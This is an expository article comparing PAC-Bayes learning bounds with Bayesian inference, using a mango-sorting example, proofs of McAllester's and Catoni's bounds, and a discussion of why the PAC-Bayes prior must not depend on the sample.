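# PAC-Bayes and Bayesian inference: what a data-independent prior does for learning guarantees

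## Two frameworks that begin with a prior

PAC-Bayes and Bayesian inference are frameworks for learning from data that start with a probability distribution over candidate explanations, the *prior*, and end with another, the *posterior*. In Bayesian inference, the older and more familiar framework, the prior expresses what someone believes before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule turns it into what they should believe afterwards. PAC-Bayes belongs to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule that fits past examples will also work on new ones. It gives upper limits on a learned predictor's error rate that hold whether or not anyone believes the prior.

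### A small classification problem

Suppose a packing house wants to sort mangoes into ripe and unripe using a softness score between 0 and 10. A *hypothesis*, or predictor, is a candidate rule for sorting them. The packing house considers nine rules. Rule 1 classifies a mango as ripe if its score is at least 1, rule 2 if its score is at least 2, and so on up to rule 9.

A *loss* measures how bad a prediction is. Here it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss on a new mango, which here is its error rate. The packing house can't compute the risk, because it depends on the unknown distribution of mangoes, but it can cut open 200 mangoes and count each rule's mistakes. The *empirical risk* is the average loss on that sample. Suppose rules 1 to 9 make 70, 55, 40, 28, 22, 20, 21, 30 and 47 mistakes. Rule 6 does best, with an empirical risk of 20/200 = 0.10.

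This count is informative about future mangoes only if the sample resembles them. The usual assumption is that the data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every mango, in the sample or later, comes from the same distribution and no mango influences another.

If the packing house had chosen rule 6 before cutting anything open, a standard inequality would limit how far the rule's true risk could lie above its empirical risk of 0.10. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the sample size. With n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.087. But the packing house chose rule 6 because it scored best on the sample, and the best of nine scores tends to understate the true risk. To cover all nine rules at once, ln(1/δ)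 has to become ln(9/δ), which raises the margin to 0.114. Alquier explains the extra logarithm as the amount added to the bound for learning which predictor is best. With infinitely many rules that amount is infinite, so the bound has to use something other than the number of rules.

Guarantees of this form are called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, a name that comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Alquier explains that Valiant studied the case where some rule in the set never errs. In that case, the learned rule's risk is, with high probability ("probably"), close to ("approximately") the correct value, zero. Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time, but Guedj (2019) notes in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* that the term no longer includes this condition.

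Shawe-Taylor (2021), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis*, describes δ as the probability of being misled by the training set. This probability is over the random draw of the sample. If a thousand packing houses each cut open 200 mangoes from the same supply and used δ = 0.05, we would expect the inequality to fail for at most about fifty of their samples, but no packing house could tell whether its own sample was one of them.

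### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian begins by assigning a probability to each of the nine rules. Any interesting problem requires this step, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show why with a counting argument in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose every function from 19 inputs to 19 possible outputs has equal prior probability. Observing the outputs at three inputs leaves 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, that fit the data. At any fourth input, exactly one nineteenth of these functions give each possible output, so the learner has memorised three points and knows nothing about the rest. To learn, it has to favour some functions over others before the data arrive.

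Considering only nine threshold rules is already a strong preference. Suppose the growers add that a cut-off of 5 has usually been about right, so the packing house sets π(5) = 1/2 and gives each of the other eight rules 1/16.

The Bayesian next needs a *likelihood*, the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the observed data. A rule only answers "ripe" or "unripe", so the Bayesian has to add a model of how mistakes happen. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) uses the simplest one, in which the true label is the rule's answer, flipped with some fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1, a rule with k mistakes assigns the 200 labels a probability of 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, and each further mistake divides the likelihood by nine.

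*Bayes' rule* multiplies the two and rescales:

posterior(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h) / evidence

The *evidence*, or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior sum to one. Rule 5 starts with eight times the prior weight of rule 6 but makes two more mistakes, which divides its likelihood by 81 relative to rule 6. Rule 7 makes one more mistake than rule 6, which divides its likelihood by nine. The posterior is about 81/98 for rule 6, 9/98 for rule 7 and 8/98 for rule 5, with almost no probability on the others.

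So after 200 mangoes the packing house should be about 83% sure of rule 6, provided that one of the nine rules is true, that labels flip one time in ten, and that the prior was a fair statement of its beliefs. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) set a similar condition when they argue that Bayes' rule is the one coherent way to update beliefs, "assuming well-specified distributions".

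### The PAC-Bayes answer

PAC-Bayes keeps the prior π and lets the learner end with any distribution ρ over the rules. To use ρ, the packing house draws a rule from it for each mango. The risk of ρ is the average of the rules' risks, weighted by ρ, and its empirical risk is the same weighted average of their empirical risks.

To measure how far ρ has moved from π, the theory uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

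KL(ρ‖π) = the average, under ρ, of ln(ρ(h)/π(h))

The divergence is zero when ρ equals π and positive otherwise. If ρ puts all its weight on a single rule h, the divergence is ln(1/π(h)), which is ln 2 = 0.69 for rule 5 and ln 16 = 2.77 for rule 6. If ρ puts weight on a rule with no prior probability, the divergence is infinite. Bayesian updating also leaves such a rule with zero probability, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

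The central result is a bound due to the computer scientist David McAllester. Fix π without looking at the sample, and take a loss between 0 and 1 and i.i.d. data. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the following holds for every ρ at once:

risk(ρ) ≤ empirical risk(ρ) + √[ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln((n+2)/δ)) / (2n−1) ]

The table works it out for four choices of ρ, with n = 200 and δ = 0.05.

| Choice of ρ | Empirical risk | KL(ρ‖π) | Square-root term | Bound on the risk |
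|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, unchanged | 0.152 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.296 |
| All weight on rule 6 | 0.100 | 2.77 | 0.167 | 0.267 |
| All weight on rule 5 | 0.110 | 0.69 | 0.150 | 0.260 |
| The Bayesian posterior above | 0.101 | 2.02 | 0.161 | 0.262 |

The first term is smaller for rules that fit the data better. The KL term is smaller for rule 5 than for rule 6, and in this sample the difference is enough to give rule 5 a slightly lower bound even though it makes more mistakes. With 2,000 mangoes and the same error rates, rule 6 has the lower bound, 0.158 compared with 0.163 for rule 5, because the divisor 2n−1 shrinks everything under the root, including the influence of the prior.

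Demanding more confidence raises the bound only slightly, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the bound for rule 6 from 0.267 to 0.278. A small sample raises it much more. With five mangoes and one mistake, the bound for rule 6 is 1.13, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Learning theorists call such a bound *vacuous*.

The bound holds for every ρ at once, so the 5% chance of a misleading sample covers all the distributions together. The packing house can therefore study the data, try a thousand versions of ρ and keep whichever gives the lowest bound. McAllester showed that for a finite set of rules, the lowest bound comes from a Gibbs posterior, which weights each rule by its prior probability times an exponential penalty on its mistakes. The packing house must, however, choose the prior without using the data.

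Suppose the softness meter is so fine that no two mangoes share a score, and the prior π expresses no preference: it is uniform over every possible way of labelling the scores. Many labellings fit all 200 mangoes, so the empirical risk can fall to zero. But each mango rules out half of the remaining labellings, and the KL divergence reaches 200 × ln 2, about 139. The bound on the risk is then 0.61, worse than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. As in the counting argument of Ebtekar and colleagues, the Bayesian posterior carries no information about unseen cases, and the PAC-Bayes bound gives no useful guarantee about them.

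The KL divergence is unnecessary for nine rules. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) starts from a simpler bound for a single rule h, whose margin is √[(ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]. For rule 6 the margin is 0.220, well below 0.267. This bound fails when the cut-off can be any number between 0 and 10, because a continuous prior gives each exact cut-off probability zero, which makes ln(1/π(h)) infinite. For a distribution ρ over a range of cut-offs, the KL divergence from the prior can still be finite. If π is uniform from 0 to 10 and ρ is uniform over a stretch half a unit wide, the divergence is ln 20, about 3.0. PAC-Bayes uses distributions because they can keep the bound finite even when there are infinitely many rules to count.

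The bound appears in the literature with different constants. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) credits the form above to McAllester's 1999 work. McAllester's 2003 statement has ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 in place of ln((n+2)/δ). Guedj gives a sharper version, as do Haußmann and colleagues, with ln(2√n/δ) in the numerator and 2n in the denominator. For rule 6, McAllester's 2003 version gives 0.281, the one used here gives 0.267, and the sharper one gives 0.251. The sharper version implies the one used here because 2√n is less than n+2.

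### Where PAC-Bayes came from

The first result of this kind appeared in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997). Bayesians already used the evidence to compare models, and David MacKay had conjectured that high evidence correlates with good performance on new data. The lecture slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Shawe-Taylor, 2010) present the 1997 paper as the first formal link between evidence and performance on new data. The paper's bound depends on the volume of the largest ball that fits inside the version space, which is the set of parameter values that classify every training example correctly. Roughly, the guarantee is good if a large region of parameter space fits the data.

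A year later, McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved guarantees for an arbitrary prior over an arbitrary set of hypotheses. According to the abstract of the journal version (McAllester, 1999), the aim was to let a learner use an informative prior, one that encodes what it expects of the problem, and still have guarantees in every i.i.d. setting, even when those expectations are wrong. This combined the informative priors of Bayesian methods with the guarantees of PAC theory.

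In the 1998 theorem, the learner picked a subset of hypotheses and drew from a posterior that was the prior restricted to that subset. McAllester's later theorem, stated above, allowed any distribution as the posterior. The likelihood also dropped out of the framework over the same few years. The 1999 abstract describes "Bayesian" algorithms, in quotation marks, that trade off a prior probability against a likelihood for the training data, whereas the 2003 theorem uses only a loss.

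PAC-Bayes keeps the Bayesian terms "prior" and "posterior" but uses them somewhat differently. Guedj calls them "now different objects" from their Bayesian namesakes, since a PAC-Bayes prior may favour some predictors because they are sparse or quick to compute, even if no one thinks they are more likely to be true. Rivasplata and colleagues call the prior "an analytical device", which the learning algorithm may never use. McAllester's advice to give high prior probability to the rules one expects to fit well was closer to Bayesian habit, but it is advice about getting a good bound. As Shawe-Taylor put it in 2010, a poor prior affects the quality of the bound but not its validity. If a packing house had given rule 6 a prior probability of one in a million, its bound would still be valid but would loosen from 0.267 to 0.335.

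### What the likelihood commits the Bayesian to

Both frameworks fix a prior in advance. Bayesian inference also fixes a likelihood, which leaves the learner no choice of posterior. Shawe-Taylor, comparing the two frameworks, describes the Bayesian posterior as "uniquely defined by prior and statistical model".

In the mango example, the posterior depends heavily on that second commitment. If we keep the same prior and the same 200 labels but assume that labels flip three times in ten instead of one in ten, each further mistake divides the likelihood by only 7/3. The posterior moves to 51% on rule 5, 34% on rule 6 and 15% on rule 7, so a different rule is now the most probable even though the data are the same. A Bayesian has to choose a noise rate or put a prior on that too.

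In PAC-Bayes, the two posteriors are two more choices of ρ. The second has the lower bound, 0.256 against 0.262, but this is not evidence that the higher noise rate is the true one. The same inequality holds for both posteriors and for distributions that no likelihood would have produced, so the packing house may use any of them.

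## Why the PAC-Bayes prior must not depend on the data

A PAC-Bayes bound lets the learner try any number of posteriors on one sample, but the prior must not depend on that sample. The proof uses this condition in a single step, which fails without it.

### The proof in five steps

Several PAC-Bayes bounds share the same skeleton. The easiest to prove is one that Alquier credits to the mathematician Olivier Catoni. Write R(h) for the risk of a rule h and r(h) for its empirical risk, and R(ρ) and r(ρ) for their averages under a distribution ρ. Take i.i.d. data, a loss between 0 and 1, and a positive number λ fixed before the sample arrives. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, for every ρ at once:

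R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + λ/(8n) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ

**Change of measure.** This step involves no data. For any function f of the rules and any distributions ρ and π,

E_ρ[f] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^f]

where E_ρ and E_π are averages under ρ and π. This is the *change-of-measure inequality*, which follows from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan. To derive it, split f(h) into ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) plus ln(e^f(h) × π(h)/ρ(h)) and average both parts under ρ. The first part averages to the KL divergence. The logarithm is concave, so the second part averages to at most the logarithm of the average of e^f × π/ρ under ρ. There ρ cancels, which leaves the average of e^f under π.

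Suppose two rules each have prior probability 1/2, and f is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. Then ln E_π[e^f] is 1.43. Moving all the weight to the second rule raises the average of f from 1 to 2. The KL divergence is then 0.69, so the right-hand side is 2.13 and the inequality holds. The two sides are equal when ρ is proportional to π × e^f, which is why Gibbs posteriors minimise bounds of this kind.

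**An exponential moment.** Now let f(h) = λ[R(h) − r(h)], which is large for rules whose risk the sample understates. The inequality becomes

λ[R(ρ) − r(ρ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln Z, with Z = E_π[e^(λ[R(h) − r(h)])]

Z depends on the sample but not on the posterior ρ. Seldin (2025) identifies this as the key observation in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. Because the same random number Z applies to every posterior, controlling it covers all of them, even when there are infinitely many rules.

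**The swap.** To control Z, we need its average over all the samples that might have been drawn, E_S[Z]. This is an average over samples of an average over rules, and the proof reverses the order:

E_S E_π[e^(λ[R(h) − r(h)])] = E_π E_S[e^(λ[R(h) − r(h)])]

With nine rules, Z is a sum of nine terms, each multiplied by a prior weight π(h). If the weights are the same for every sample, they are constants and can come outside the average over samples; otherwise they have to stay inside. Fubini's theorem extends the result for fixed weights to infinitely many rules.

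After the swap, the inner average is over samples S, with the rule h fixed. The empirical risk r(h) is the mean of n independent losses between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives E_S[e^(λ[R(h) − r(h)])] ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)). This bound is the same for every rule, so averaging over π gives E_S[Z] ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)).

By **Markov's inequality**, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1−δ, ln Z is at most λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ). Substituting this into the second step and dividing by λ gives the bound.

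For the packing house with its 200 mangoes and δ = 0.05, λ = 100 gives a bound of 0.220 for rule 6, against 0.267 from McAllester's version. This improvement depends on choosing a suitable λ in advance, which McAllester's version doesn't require. λ = 10 gives a bound of 0.683.

Seldin proves the sharper version of McAllester's bound in the same way, but with f = n × kl(r(h)‖R(h)), where kl is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities r(h) and R(h). For a fixed rule, the average of e^f over samples is at most 2√n, which gives the term ln(2√n/δ) in the numerator. The proof uses the same swap and requires the same condition on the prior.

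### What the prior does not have to be

The proof requires only that π be the same distribution for every sample, so the prior does not have to be true, and nobody has to believe it. McLatchie (2025) remarks in *Prior choice in PAC Bayes* that whether π is really a belief is "sort of irrelevant as far as the maths is concerned".

An engineer can train a classifier by a method that uses no prior and introduce π afterwards to compute the KL divergence, as long as the sample had no influence on π. Writing π down earlier is not required, but it makes the independence easier to believe.

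If the learner ignores the sample and keeps ρ = π, the KL term vanishes and the bound is the same as for a single rule chosen in advance. Seldin compares a PAC-Bayes bound to a restaurant where customers pay on the way out for the dishes they took. Older bounds, which depend on the size of the whole set of rules, are more like a buffet with a fixed price at the door.

### A prior chosen after the fact

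Suppose someone labels 1,000 different inputs by tossing a fair coin for each, and will label all future inputs the same way. Every classifier then has a true error rate of 50%, but a learner that memorizes the 1,000 labels has an empirical risk of zero.

The learner now announces a "prior" that puts all its weight on this classifier. The posterior puts all its weight there too, so KL(ρ‖π) = 0. With δ = 0.05, McAllester's bound becomes

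0 + √[ln(1002/0.05)/1999] = 0.070

The claimed error rate is at most 7%, but the true rate is 50%. δ does not explain this failure, because it allows the bound to fail on only 5% of samples and this claim fails on every sample.

The proof fails at the step that swaps the average over samples with the average over the prior. For every sample, the "prior" puts all its mass on a classifier with R = 1/2 and r = 0, so Z is always e^(λ/2). With λ = 155, which is about the best value for n = 1000 when the KL divergence is zero, Z is about 4 × 10³³. Swapping the averages and applying Hoeffding's lemma would have limited the average of Z to about 20, but the lemma requires a classifier that stays fixed while the sample varies, and here the classifier changes with the sample.

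Rivasplata and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that holds for any prior, including one that depends on the sample. Their inequality contains the term ln ξ, where ξ is the average of Z over samples. In the memorising example ln ξ is λ/2, which gives a valid bound on the risk of 1/2 + ln(20)/155 = 0.519. A data-free prior is a convenient way to keep ξ small, because the averages over samples and over the prior can then be swapped. Anyone who uses the sample to choose the prior has to limit ξ another way, or set aside part of the data for choosing the prior. The other two usual assumptions, bounded losses and i.i.d. data, are also used only to bound ξ.

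A data-independent prior for this problem is uniform over all possible labelings of the inputs, as with the very fine softness meter. If the posterior is uniform over the labelings that fit the sample, the KL divergence is 1000 × ln 2, about 693, and McAllester's bound is 0.59, which is correct but again useless.

Statisticians call this general mistake *double dipping*, which the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) describes as using the same data to select a question and to answer it. Ordinary tests and confidence intervals then lose their guarantees, as the PAC-Bayes bound does when its prior depends on the data. The review traces worries about the practice to the 1940s and quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992.

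### Violations that are harder to see

A prior fixed over a set of parameters still depends on the data if the data determine which predictor each parameter setting represents. This mistake is easier to make than putting a prior on a memorised answer, which few people would do.

Take a neural network whose output on input x is f(θ, x), where θ is its list of weights. After training has produced weights θ*, one can replace the network by its straight-line approximation around them:

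f(θ*, x) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

Here J(x) contains the slopes of the output with respect to each weight, measured at θ*. PAC-Bayes bounds are much easier to calculate for models that are linear in θ. With Gaussian distributions the KL divergence has a simple formula, and the bound can stay small even when weights far outnumber examples. One approach is therefore to train the network, linearise it at θ*, choose a Gaussian prior centred on θ = 0 and apply the theorem.

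The Gaussian gives a prior over predictors that depends on the data, even though neither its centre nor its width came from the sample. The proof requires a fixed distribution over predictors, but the training data determined which predictor each θ stands for. Even θ = 0 stands for f(θ*, x) − J(x)θ*, which depends on the training labels. A different sample would have given a different θ* and different slopes, and so a different prior over predictors. The weights in Z would change with the sample, and the swap would fail. If the Gaussian were instead narrow and centred on θ*, the memorising example would apply almost unchanged.

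Linearising the network at its random initial weights avoids the problem, provided those weights were drawn without using the data. The linearised model may approximate the trained network poorly, in which case the bound is valid but applies to the linearised model rather than the trained network.

A similar condition appears in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026), which studies information that is available during training but may be missing at prediction time. The analysis maps a prior over predictors that use this information to a prior over predictors that don't. The map uses a conditional probability distribution that the paper assumes is independent of the sample. Estimating this distribution from the sample would make the new prior depend on the sample, even though the original prior was fixed, and Catoni's bound would no longer apply.

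If both the prior and the map are fixed independently of the sample, the mapped prior is admissible. *PAC–Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces* (2026) proves this for maps that group parameter settings with the same risks. It also shows that these maps never increase the KL divergence, so they never loosen the bound.

### What the prior may depend on

The prior may depend on anything that doesn't vary with the random draw of the sample, such as the sample size. A packing house that knows it will cut open 200 mangoes may choose a different prior than it would for 2,000.

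The prior can also depend on earlier data. If the packing house tested mangoes last season, it can use last season's posterior as this season's prior, as a Bayesian would, as long as it computes the new bound from this season's mangoes alone. The bound is valid even if the old mangoes came from a different supply, but if they were very different, the prior will probably be poor and the bound loose.

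The prior may even depend on the unknown distribution that generates the data. McLatchie describes Catoni's *localised prior*, which multiplies π(h) by e^(−βR(h)) for some positive β and rescales, so that rules with a low true risk get more weight. The proof still holds because R(h) doesn't depend on the sample, but nobody can compute the KL divergence because R(h) is unknown. Replacing R(h) with the empirical risk r(h) removes the unobservable quantity but makes the prior depend on the sample, as *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) notes for a prior of this type. Catoni kept the localised prior in the proof and showed that, with high probability, a computable quantity limits the KL divergence from it.

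One can even ask which admissible prior is best. McLatchie considers a bound on the average risk over all samples, in which the prior appears only through the average KL divergence. Setting π equal to the posterior would bring this to zero, but that is the forbidden move from the memorising example. Let ρ̄ be the average of the posteriors that the learner would reach over all possible samples. Then

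E_S[KL(ρ‖π)] = E_S[KL(ρ‖ρ̄)] + KL(ρ̄‖π)

Only the last term involves π, and it is zero when π = ρ̄. The prior is allowed to be ρ̄ because ρ̄ is an average over samples and doesn't depend on the one observed. Computing ρ̄, however, would require knowing the data distribution. The remaining term is the *mutual information* between the sample and the chosen hypothesis, which measures how much the hypothesis reveals about the sample.

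With random labels, every labeling of the sample is equally likely, so the average posterior ρ̄ is uniform over all labelings. This is the data-independent prior used earlier, so its KL divergence of 693 is the smallest average that any admissible prior can achieve for that posterior. The useless bound of 0.59 therefore did not result from a poor choice of prior.

Finally, the learner may use the sample to choose from a list of priors drawn up in advance, if the bound accounts for the choice. Suppose three growers each propose a prior for the nine mango rules. Each gives probability 1/2 to a favourite and 1/16 to each of the others, and the favourites are rules 5, 6 and 7. The packing house can apply McAllester's bound to each prior with δ/3 in place of δ. The chance that any of the three bounds fails is then at most δ, by the *union bound*, which adds the chances of the separate failures.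 The packing house can now look at the data and use the second grower's prior, which favours rule 6. Allowing for the choice adds ln 3, about 1.10, to the KL divergence in the bound. For rule 6 the bound is 0.259. It would have been 0.250 if the packing house had chosen that prior before seeing the data, and it was 0.267 with the prior that favoured rule 5.

In Alquier's general form, each candidate j has a weight p(j), the weights add up to one, and choosing j adds ln(1/p(j)) to the bound's complexity term. The learner can use the same method to choose λ after seeing the data. With n = 1000, a list of every whole number from 1 to 1,000 adds ln 1000, about 6.9. A list of the powers of e in that range has only seven entries and adds about 1.9, but the best λ may fall between two entries.

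To give prior weight to whatever labels turned up, the memorising learner would have needed a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, one for each possible labeling of the sample. The penalty for choosing from that list is 1000 × ln 2, which is again about 693.

### The Bayesian reason for fixing the prior first

Bayesians also warn against building the prior from the data, but for a different reason. The posterior already includes all of the sample's evidence through the likelihood, so using a prior built from the same sample counts that evidence twice.

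A coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses, and we want to estimate its probability of heads. The usual priors are the *Beta distributions*. Beta(a, b) is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with mean a/(a+b), and it becomes narrower as a and b grow. Bayes' rule adds the number of heads to a and the number of tails to b.

With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), eight heads in ten tosses give the posterior Beta(9, 3), which has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.12. Suppose an analyst instead looks at the tosses first, chooses Beta(8, 2) as a sensible prior, and then updates it on the same ten tosses. The posterior is now Beta(16, 4), with mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.087. That smaller standard deviation would be justified if Beta(8, 2) had come from ten other tosses. The probability that the coin does not favour heads falls from 3.3% to 0.2% without any new data. By repeating the update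 on the same tosses, the analyst could make the posterior as narrow as they liked.

PAC-Bayes allows Beta(16, 4) as a posterior. With the uniform distribution as π, its KL divergence is 1.06, compared with 0.75 for Beta(9, 3), and the bound includes this difference. The learner may count the data twice, or ten times, in choosing ρ, because the KL divergence measures how far ρ is from π regardless of how ρ was chosen. A Bayesian posterior has no such correction. Its width represents the uncertainty, so counting the data twice makes the reported uncertainty wrong.

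In practice, the Bayesian rule is hard to follow. Mayo (2015), in *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?*, cites the statistician James Berger's observation that experts usually state their priors after seeing the data. Mayo asks how such a prior could reflect information distinct from the data, and raises the problem of using the data twice.

The essay *good if make prior after data instead of before* argues that refusing to revise a prior after seeing the data can lead to bad conclusions in real problems, because people often can't tell which distinctions matter until then. For example, if ten tosses of the coin had alternated perfectly between heads and tails, an analyst who had considered only different biases would conclude that the coin was roughly fair. The possibility that each toss depends on the last would have had a prior probability of zero, which no data could raise.

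Adding that hypothesis late seems reasonable if the analyst gives it the weight it would have deserved before the tosses, which for most coins is very little. It becomes double counting if the weight is high because the pattern was striking. Other people would find it difficult to tell which of these happened, and the analyst may not know either. In PAC-Bayes, adding a hypothesis to the prior because of the sample invalidates the usual bound on that sample even if the weight is fair, unless the analyst had set aside some prior probability for it or can test it on new data.

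## The posterior: any distribution, or the one Bayes' rule gives

A PAC-Bayes learner may pick any posterior ρ, while a Bayesian has to use the one that Bayes' rule gives. However, minimising a common type of PAC-Bayes bound gives a posterior of the same form as the Bayesian one.

### What "any distribution" allows

Suppose an engineer has trained a neural network with a million weights on 60,000 examples. A usual choice of π is a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights, and a usual choice of ρ is a Gaussian centred on the trained ones. If both have standard deviation σ for every weight, then

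KL(ρ‖π) = (squared distance between the centres) / (2σ²)

With σ = 0.1 and training that moved each weight by 0.01, the divergence is 5,000, and the square-root term in McAllester's bound is about 0.20. If the engineer narrows ρ to a standard deviation of 0.01, the divergence rises to about 1.8 million and the bound is vacuous. The bound is therefore useful only if the network still classifies well after random noise of about 0.1 is added to every weight.

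As ρ narrows towards a single setting of the weights, the divergence grows without limit unless the prior has an atom there, meaning that it gives that exact setting positive probability. Priors over computer files have atoms. If π gives a file of k bits the probability 2⁻ᵏ, a network compressed to 10,000 bits has a divergence of 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,931.

The learner can also use an ensemble. With five trained networks and a continuous prior, ρ can be an equal mixture of five Gaussians, one around each network. Its divergence from the prior is at most the average of the five separate divergences, and up to ln 5 lower if the Gaussians don't overlap. In the mango problem, equal weights on rules 5, 6 and 7 give a bound of 0.258, slightly better than the 0.262 for the Bayesian posterior with a 10% noise rate.

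### The Gibbs posterior

With so much freedom, the learner needs a way to find a good ρ. Many PAC-Bayes bounds add the empirical risk of ρ to a multiple of its KL divergence. Let L(h) be the total loss of hypothesis h on the sample, and let the *learning rate* η be a positive number that sets the weight of the data against the prior. The learner then wants the ρ that minimises

J(ρ) = η E_ρ[L] + KL(ρ‖π)

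The solution is the *Gibbs posterior*:

ρ*(h) = π(h) e^(−ηL(h)) / Z, with Z = E_π[e^(−ηL)]

To see why, take logarithms of this definition, which gives ηL(h) = ln π(h) − ln ρ*(h) − ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels the terms in ln π and leaves

J(ρ) = KL(ρ‖ρ*) − ln Z

Only the KL divergence depends on ρ. It is zero when ρ = ρ* and positive otherwise, so ρ* is the unique minimiser and the minimum is −ln Z.

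Catoni's bound, proved above, has this form with η = λ/n. With 200 mangoes and λ = 100, η is 0.5, so each additional mistake multiplies a rule's weight by e^(−0.5), about 0.61. The Gibbs posterior puts 64% on rule 5, 22% on rule 6 and 13% on rule 7. Its bound is 0.205, compared with 0.209 for rule 5 alone and 0.220 for rule 6 alone.

This posterior is also the one Bayes' rule gives someone who believes that each label flips with probability p. Each mistake then divides the likelihood by (1−p)/p, so η = 0.5 corresponds to a flip rate of 38%. Few people would believe that rate when the best rule makes mistakes on only 10% of the sample.

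### Log loss and Bayes' rule

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, worked out what happens when the loss is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened. They start from another bound of Catoni's, for i.i.d. data and a loss between a and b. With probability at least 1−δ, for every ρ at once:

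R(ρ) ≤ a + (b−a)/(1−e^(a−b)) × [1 − e^(a − r(ρ) − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n)]

This bound depends on ρ only through r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/n, and it increases with that sum. Minimising the bound is therefore the same as minimising n r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π), which is J with η = 1. The minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, proportional to π(θ) e^(−n r(θ)).

With log loss, the total loss of a parameter value θ is minus the logarithm of its likelihood:

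n r(θ) = −ln p(data | θ), so e^(−n r(θ)) = p(data | θ)

The exponential penalty is now the likelihood, so the Gibbs posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by Z. This is Bayes' rule, and Z is the marginal likelihood. Since the minimum of J is −ln Z,

n r(ρ*) + KL(ρ*‖π) = −ln p(data)

The coin that landed heads 8 times in 10 tosses gives a numerical example of the identity. The prior is uniform over the coin's probability of heads.

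| Choice of ρ | Expected total log loss | KL(ρ‖π) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uniform prior, unchanged | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Beta(9, 3), the Bayesian posterior | 5.46 | 0.75 | 6.20 |
| Beta(16, 4), from updating a prior chosen after the tosses | 5.26 | 1.06 | 6.33 |

The marginal likelihood of the ten tosses, in the order they fell, is 1/495, so its negative natural log is 6.20. Beta(16, 4) fits the tosses better than the Bayesian posterior does, but the improvement is smaller than the increase in divergence from the prior.

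Germain and colleagues credit the identity to Peter Grünwald, who built on an observation by Tong Zhang. They present their own contribution as connecting the identity to explicit bounds on the risk.

### Why the identity gives no guarantee by itself

The identity follows from algebra, so it holds for any ten tosses, even ones that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, which a model of independent tosses describes poorly. The guarantee comes from Catoni's bound, which requires i.i.d. data, a bounded loss and a prior chosen without the sample. That bound holds for every distribution, and therefore for the Bayesian posterior.

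Requiring a bounded loss is restrictive, because log loss goes to infinity as the predicted probability of the observed outcome goes to zero. Germain and colleagues first deal with this by giving zero prior probability to parameter values whose log loss can leave the range from a to b. For the coin, we could make the prior uniform between 0.1 and 0.9, which keeps the log loss between 0.11 and 2.30. With δ = 0.05 and 8 heads in 10 tosses, the bound for the Bayesian posterior is 1.47, which is higher than the log loss of 0.69 from always giving heads a probability of one half.

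With 800 heads in 1,000 tosses the bound is 0.92, and it never falls below 0.91 however many tosses follow at the same rate, even though the true risk of the posterior approaches 0.50. The gap remains because the bound gives the data their full weight, η = 1. Germain and colleagues also give a bound that does converge to the true risk, but the Bayesian posterior doesn't minimise it. The distribution that does has η = 1/√n, which is 0.03 for 1,000 tosses.

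For unbounded losses with well-behaved tails, they prove a version of the bound whose gap depends on how much the loss varies. On simulated regression data with 20 inputs and between 10 and a million examples, it was tighter than the two bounds for bounded losses across that range, but its gap stayed at about 0.14.

The match between the two posteriors doesn't justify Bayesian updating either. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, point out that minimising an upper bound on the risk "does not justify" treating the result as an update of beliefs. They instead argue for the same formula from requirements on beliefs.

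### Choosing between models

Bayesians use the marginal likelihood to choose between models, each of which is a set of hypotheses with its own prior. A model of a fair coin gives the ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024. The model with an unknown bias gives them 1/495, about twice as much. Its best hypothesis, a bias of 0.8, gives them nearly seven times the fair coin's probability, but the model also puts prior weight on biases that fit badly, which lowers the average. Bayesians call this automatic penalty on flexible models *Occam's razor*.

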